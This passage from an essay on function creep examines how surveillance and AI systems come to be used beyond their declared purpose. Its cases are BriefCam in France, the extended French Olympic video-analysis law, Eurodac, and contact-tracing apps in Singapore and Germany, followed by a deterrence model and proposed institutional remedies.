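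The regulator can demand documents and logs once it suspects misuse. A provider that hosts the model may notice the new use and report it, and employees can report it too. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act may complain to the authority, and operators must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If an insurer skipped that notice, an applicant would see only a high premium and would have no particular reason to suspect that a model built for emergency departments was involved.

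## Do the guarantees hold when the operator wants a wider use?

An insurer that secretly runs a triage model on its applicants breaks a rule, and a regulator with good evidence can punish the insurer. A government that wants to use a system more widely often doesn't need secrecy, because it can change the rule to make the wider use part of the declared purpose.

When a system spreads from its first purpose to others, scholars call it mission creep or function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a data-processing system. Each step seems small, but together the steps produce a different kind of system. For example, a camera network that stores number plates for two weeks helps police find stolen cars. If the police start storing plates for a year, the cameras work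 as before, but the network now holds a history of where people have been. Koops argues that people who call such a change "function creep" make it visible and call for a debate about it.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that function creep should be expected rather than treated as an exception, because the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. This is the safer assumption for a verifier, who would otherwise have no reason to check again after the first inspection.

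A system's use can widen through abuse by individuals, as when police officers used Flock Safety's cameras to follow former partners. It can also widen through drift, when an organisation comes to use the system more widely, or becomes able to, without anyone deciding that it should. Or the people in charge can openly decide to widen the purpose. Technical checks help against abuse and drift because in both cases someone's conduct departs from an existing rule. After an open decision, the same checks compare conduct with the new rule, so the wider use passes, with matching hashes and a complete log.

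### Face recognition in a software update

French police started using BriefCam, a program for searching video recordings, in 2015. The gendarmerie, a military force that polices much of rural France, bought it in 2017. The program condenses hours of footage and can pick out every red car, or everyone in a certain kind of T-shirt. In November 2018, its maker added face recognition in an update without drawing users' attention to it. The feature was on by default, and only an administrator could switch it off. French law allows police to use face recognition only with specific legal authorisation, which BriefCam did not have.

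On 14 November 2023, the news site Disclose reported that police were actively using the face recognition feature. The interior minister then ordered an inquiry by three government inspectorates. *Usage de logiciels d’analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024) found that the police had never asked for face recognition and had bought most of their licences for other reasons. The feature was present in 29 licences, or 43% of the total. The inspectors learned of only one case of its use, a search that implicated nobody.

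The figure of one depends on what users remembered and chose to report. BriefCam erased its logs after 365 days, the logs didn't show which features a user had activated, and there was no central record of searches. Police units recalled 177 uses of the program between 2015 and 2023, while the gendarmerie reported 386 in 2022 and 2023 alone. Duthe and colleagues were certain that the users had answered in good faith. They may be right, since robbers often wear masks and night-time footage is poor, which makes searching for clothing more useful than searching for faces. But the logs couldn't confirm or refute Disclose's report, as they could have if they had recorded which features were used.

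The French data protection authority, CNIL, ran its own investigation, but its inspectors could not examine BriefCam when they visited a gendarmerie intelligence unit in May 2024 because the unit had already uninstalled it. CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024) held that the one known use, during the riots of summer 2023, was illegal. The unit had described the feature as closer to a search for similar appearance, but a ministry document suggested that officers had used it to look for a particular person's face. CNIL also found that the national police had used BriefCam for eight years before declaring it. However, CNIL (2024) found no sign that the national police or gendarmerie analysed live video.

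BriefCam is a clear case of drift, because nobody seems to have decided that French police should have this ability. In 2017, a police directorate asked the ministry's lawyers about rules for video analysis and received no answer. Until 2023, the ministry had not classified BriefCam as software that needs a magistrate's permission in each case. Officers therefore didn't ask for permission or mention the program in their case files, and judges had no way of knowing about it.

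Technical checks could have caught this early. The November 2018 update changed the program's hash, so a rule requiring review of every new version would have prompted a question about the new feature. CNIL asked the ministry to act within two months to prevent the use of face recognition. It suggested a lock that only an administrator can open, with an automatic alert if anyone switches the feature back on, but preferred a version without the feature. Canon, which owns BriefCam, had removed face recognition on 1 January 2024 from the software it sells in France.

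### An Olympic experiment that outlasted the Olympics

In May 2023, France passed a law for the 2024 Paris Olympics that allowed software to analyse live video at sports, cultural and recreational events. The software alerts security staff to possible signs of terrorism or serious threats to people's safety, such as unusual crowd movements. It may not use face recognition. The law called the scheme an experiment and set an end date in March 2025. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) approved the scheme with reservations.

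Parliament first tried to extend the experiment through a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck that extension down in April 2025 because it was unrelated to the original bill, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group. The government then added an extension to the law for the 2030 Winter Olympics, moving the end date to 31 December 2027. A speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, supported prolonging the experiment but approved of ending it before the 2030 Games, because an experiment is not meant to be permanent.

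In July 2026, the government asked to extend the experiment by three years. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N°907* (2026) extended it to the end of 2030. It also widened the experiment to cover political events, such as international summits, as well as buildings and public places listed by the interior minister, which might include tourist sites. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports that on 14 August the Constitutional Council upheld most of the resulting law, known as RIPOST.

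The government said the amendment strictly maintained the purpose of preventing terrorism and serious harm. The wording of that purpose is unchanged, but it now covers more places and longer periods. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) points out that officials had already applied the wording to Taylor Swift concerts and football matches. It adds that an authorisation can now last three months and that officials can renew it for as long as the threat continues. A verifier who checked only whether each use had the declared purpose would have found nothing wrong at any stage.

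The experiment's results did not clearly support expansion. During the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 2 février 2026* (2026), a deputy quoted the official evaluation, which found that performance varied between uses and was still uncertain for crowd movements. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, a group of opposition deputies, tried to keep the 2027 end date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the technology works. The government argued that testing it in more varied settings would produce better evidence. This is reasonable research design, but it means that inconclusive results became a reason to continue, and good results would surely have been one too.

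RIPOST also changed how long police can keep scanned number plates and when they can consult them. Under the old rules, if a plate matched nothing in the police databases, the system kept it for 15 days and nobody could consult it. According to the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills, the draft law extended storage to a year. Police can consult the data freely for the first month, whether or not there was a match, and need a magistrate's permission after that. The Conseil d'État considered this proportionate because investigations into organised crime can take many months.

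The EU had widened Eurodac, its fingerprint database, in a similar way. Eurodac began operating in 2003 to help determine which country should handle an asylum application. Regulation (EU) No 603/2013 added a new purpose by opening it to police forces and Europol from July 2015 for investigations of terrorism and other serious crimes. As safeguards, police must search other databases first, and a separate authority must verify each request. A log entry showing a police search would have proved misuse in 2014 but could have been routine in 2016. Because Eurodac stores asylum seekers' fingerprints for up to ten years, the change also affected people who had given theirs under the earlier rule.

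### What police could ask of contact-tracing apps

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments introduced apps with nearly the same declared purpose but very different designs. Police interest in the data unintentionally tested those designs.

#### Singapore's promise

Singapore's TraceTogether app recorded which users had been near each other, and the government held the data that users submitted. From at least mid-2020, several ministers gave blanket assurances that the data would be used only for contact tracing, according to a speech by the opposition Workers' Party (2021). By then, the police had already requested some of it while investigating the fatal stabbing of a jogger on 10 May 2020, but Mothership (2021) reports that the suspect had not installed the app.

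The public learned of the police's power on 4 January 2021, when Tan (2021) told Parliament that the Criminal Procedure Code lets police obtain any data for criminal investigations, including TraceTogether data (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). By then, 78% of the population used the system. BloombergQuint's *Singapore Used Contact Tracing Data in Case Involving Murder* reports that the TraceTogether website replaced its promise about contact tracing with a statement about police access. The minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, said he had forgotten about the Code when he gave his assurances. Techgoondu (2021) reports that he learned of the problem only in October, five months after the police request.

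The government then proposed a law that would limit police use to serious offences, as MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) explains. This would allow less use than the police's existing power did, but more than the promise had. According to Shanmugam's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, the police had made only the one request.

Attestation of TraceTogether's servers would not have exposed the false promise, because the software was doing what its designers intended. The people who made the promise had overlooked a law that already applied. A public log of every disclosure to another agency would have exposed the false promise in May 2020, before most people had joined.

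#### Two German apps

Luca, an app from a private German company, recorded visits to restaurants and other venues, with each visitor's name, address and phone number. German law was much stricter than Singapore's. Only health authorities could access the encrypted records, according to The National's *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022).

In November 2021, a man in Mainz fell to his death after leaving a restaurant. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) reports that police and prosecutors looking for witnesses persuaded the local health authority to obtain records from the app, Luca, for them. According to 9to5Mac (2022), this apparently involved faking an infection at the restaurant. The investigators received data on 21 people. The Local reports that prosecutors apologised after a public outcry and that the data protection authority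 opened an inquiry. Luca's maker said that authorities often asked it for data and that it routinely refused.

In Corona-Warn-App, the German government's own app, by contrast, phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth and stored the codes they received. A user who tested positive could upload the codes their phone had sent, and every other phone downloaded the list and compared it with the codes it had stored. The server received no data on who had met whom, or where, so even a valid court order would have given a prosecutor only a list of random codes.

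In a joint statement from April 2021, published by the Horst Görtz Institute, IT experts had already said that developers should, where they could, make it technically impossible to use contact-tracing systems for other purposes. They cited Corona-Warn-App as a good example. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Vulnerability in contact tracing app Luca*, the experts criticised Luca for its centralised design and its dependence on a single private company.

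#### Design or law

The two German apps are the better comparison, because they operated in the same country with the same police. Luca had an explicit legal limit, which failed at least once. Corona-Warn-App held almost nothing that police could have used, so its protection didn't depend on a legal limit. This suggests that the design of the apps mattered more than the legal limit.

Law still explains a good deal. If Luca's maker did routinely refuse requests, the legal limit probably stopped many uses for each one that got through. Singapore's Code, by contrast, gave the police a right to the data. Law also determined what happened afterwards, as the German prosecutors had to apologise and promise to stop, while Singapore's police kept a narrower version of their power. Three apps are also a very small sample.

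A drawback of Corona-Warn-App's design was that health officials couldn't use it to see where people had become infected. Its guarantees also depended on the software not changing. The government could have released an update that uploaded more data, but the app's source code was public, so outsiders could have noticed the change before installing it.

The same approach would work for some AI systems. If the declared purpose of a number-plate camera is to find stolen cars, the camera could store a list of stolen plates, check each passing car against it and immediately delete any plate that doesn't match. Police would then have no history to search for other purposes. They also couldn't trace where a murderer's car went last week, and many people would consider that too great a loss. It can be right to accept a wider use openly, and Singapore's Parliament was at least able to debate one once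 it knew about the police request.

### Limits that held

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, so anyone who judges purpose limits by them alone will conclude that the limits nearly always fail.

Suppose 1,000 systems are in use and 50 of them are used beyond their declared purpose. Journalists report 30 of these, along with 10 of the 950 that are used only as declared. A reader would see 40 cases, three-quarters of them failures, although the true failure rate is 5%. Reported cases can also understate the failure rate, since some failures stay hidden. French police, for example, used BriefCam for eight years before Disclose reported it.

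Limits that hold attract less attention, but recent French law provides several examples. LCP's *Justice criminelle* (2026) reports that on 23 July 2026 the Constitutional Council struck down a plan to let police use recreational DNA tests to solve old cases. La Quadrature du Net reports that a joint committee of both houses removed a provision from RIPOST that would have legalised video analysis in shops, although many shops use such software anyway. A court upheld the first limit and legislators upheld the second, and neither case involved a technical check.

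A fairer test would choose systems when they start and follow all of them. Contact-tracing apps would suit this well. BloombergQuint cites a count of 120 such apps in 71 countries in October 2020, of which 19 had no privacy policy. A researcher could trace what happened to the data from each app, including the uneventful cases, and compare centralised designs with phone-based ones.

### When a wider use pays

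A simple model shows how much detection is needed to discourage misuse. Let B be the operator's benefit from diverting a system to another use, p the chance that somebody detects and punishes the diversion, and F the penalty. An operator that cares only about money will divert the system if

B > p × F

With a 2% chance of detection and a penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty is $20,000. If the insurer with the triage model saves $5 on each of 40,000 applicants, it gains $200,000, ten times the expected penalty. To deter it, a regulator would need to raise the chance of detection above 20% or the penalty above $10 million.

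Monitoring for longer doesn't necessarily deter misuse. Suppose the insurer gains $30,000 from each month of misuse and faces a 2% monthly chance of detection, which gives it an expected loss of $20,000 a month. Its chance of being caught within two years is about 38%, but each additional month of misuse still gains it more than it expects to lose.

The figure for p is the product of several probabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody examines the operator's records, a 20% chance that the records include the diverted runs, a 40% chance that the examiner recognises them and a 50% chance that the authority then imposes the penalty. In that case p is 2%. If attested software recorded every run, the records would be certain to include the diverted runs, so p would rise to 10% and the threshold to $100,000. But an operator that controls the evidence can push the chance that the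 records include those runs towards zero, and then no realistic penalty is large enough.

The inspecting authority also has to decide whether inspections are worth the cost. Suppose an inspection costs $10,000 and always finds a diversion, and that stopping one is worth $200,000 to the public. An authority that weighs costs against benefits will inspect only if it expects at least 5% of operators to be cheating. In the standard game-theory model of inspection, cheating settles at about that rate. A higher penalty doesn't change the rate, because the authority can then inspect less often with the same effect, but cutting the cost of an inspection to $5,000 lowers it to 2.5%. This is a good argument for logs and attestations that a machine can check. The authority can also do better by fixing an inspection rate in advance and keeping to it even in years when it finds nothing.

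Providers often know more than the authority, but a provider that reports a customer may lose the contract, along with other customers who fear the same treatment. The French police and gendarmerie spent roughly €1.3 million on BriefCam. Canon could risk upsetting them, and it removed face recognition within seven weeks of Disclose's article. A small company with one ministry as its main customer would find that much harder. Even Microsoft, which doesn't depend on one ministry, cut off only some of its services to the Israeli military and continued to provide the rest.

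The model fits public bodies less well because what they gain from a wider use isn't financial. The police in Singapore wanted to find a murderer, and the prosecutors in Mainz wanted witnesses to a death. People with such motives may not think they are misusing anything, so a small risk of punishment is unlikely to stop them.

### Remedies outside the operator's control

Several institutional measures could raise the chance of detection or reduce what an operator gains, though each has already failed somewhere.

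**Outside custody of logs and keys.** Most of BriefCam's users were also its administrators, so the people whose conduct needed checking managed the software. If BriefCam had immediately sent an outside body each log entry, including the feature used and the case number, CNIL could have investigated even after the gendarmerie uninstalled the software. Having an outside body hold the keys is less dependable on its own. In Mainz, a health authority controlled access to Luca's records and gave them to the police. Requiring two organisations with different interests, such as a health authority and a data protection authority, to approve each release would be safer.

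Requiring a warrant lets a magistrate judge the purpose of a search, which software can't do. French law already required a magistrate's permission to use programs like BriefCam, but magistrates tended to approve analysis software in general, without naming a program. A program could enforce the requirement by opening a recording only after it receives a digital token that the court has signed for that case. Face recognition could require a separate token.

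The French experiment shows how easily a legislature can move an expiry date. The date still had some value because it forced the government to ask again in public and gave the Constitutional Council a chance to reject one extension. It would have been more useful if the law had tied renewal to a result, for example by requiring independent evaluators to find that the software met a preset target. A later parliament could repeal that condition too, but it would have to do so openly.

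Deletion protects people even if the law is openly changed to allow a wider use, because the deleted data can't be brought back. But it doesn't protect data collected after the change. France's move from 15 days to a year affects every plate that the cameras scan from now on. Deletion can also destroy evidence of misuse. French police must erase personal data from this kind of analysis when an investigation closes, and after three years at the latest. Duthe and colleagues note that this rule would have limited BriefCam's records even if the program had kept them longer. A system can avoid this conflict by deleting the footage and faces but keeping a record of who searched, when, with which feature and for which case.

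Fines have little effect when one part of a government pays another, and French law doesn't let CNIL fine the state at all. CNIL instead reminded the interior ministry of its legal duties and gave it two months to correct the problems. Penalties on individual officials might have more effect, but they would be unfair to officers who used software that their superiors had supplied and approved. Courts can also refuse evidence that police obtained outside the permitted purpose. This removes the benefit of misuse, so it can deter even people who don't expect punishment. But a judge can only exclude evidence if the case file shows where it came from, and the files in the BriefCam cases never mentioned the program.
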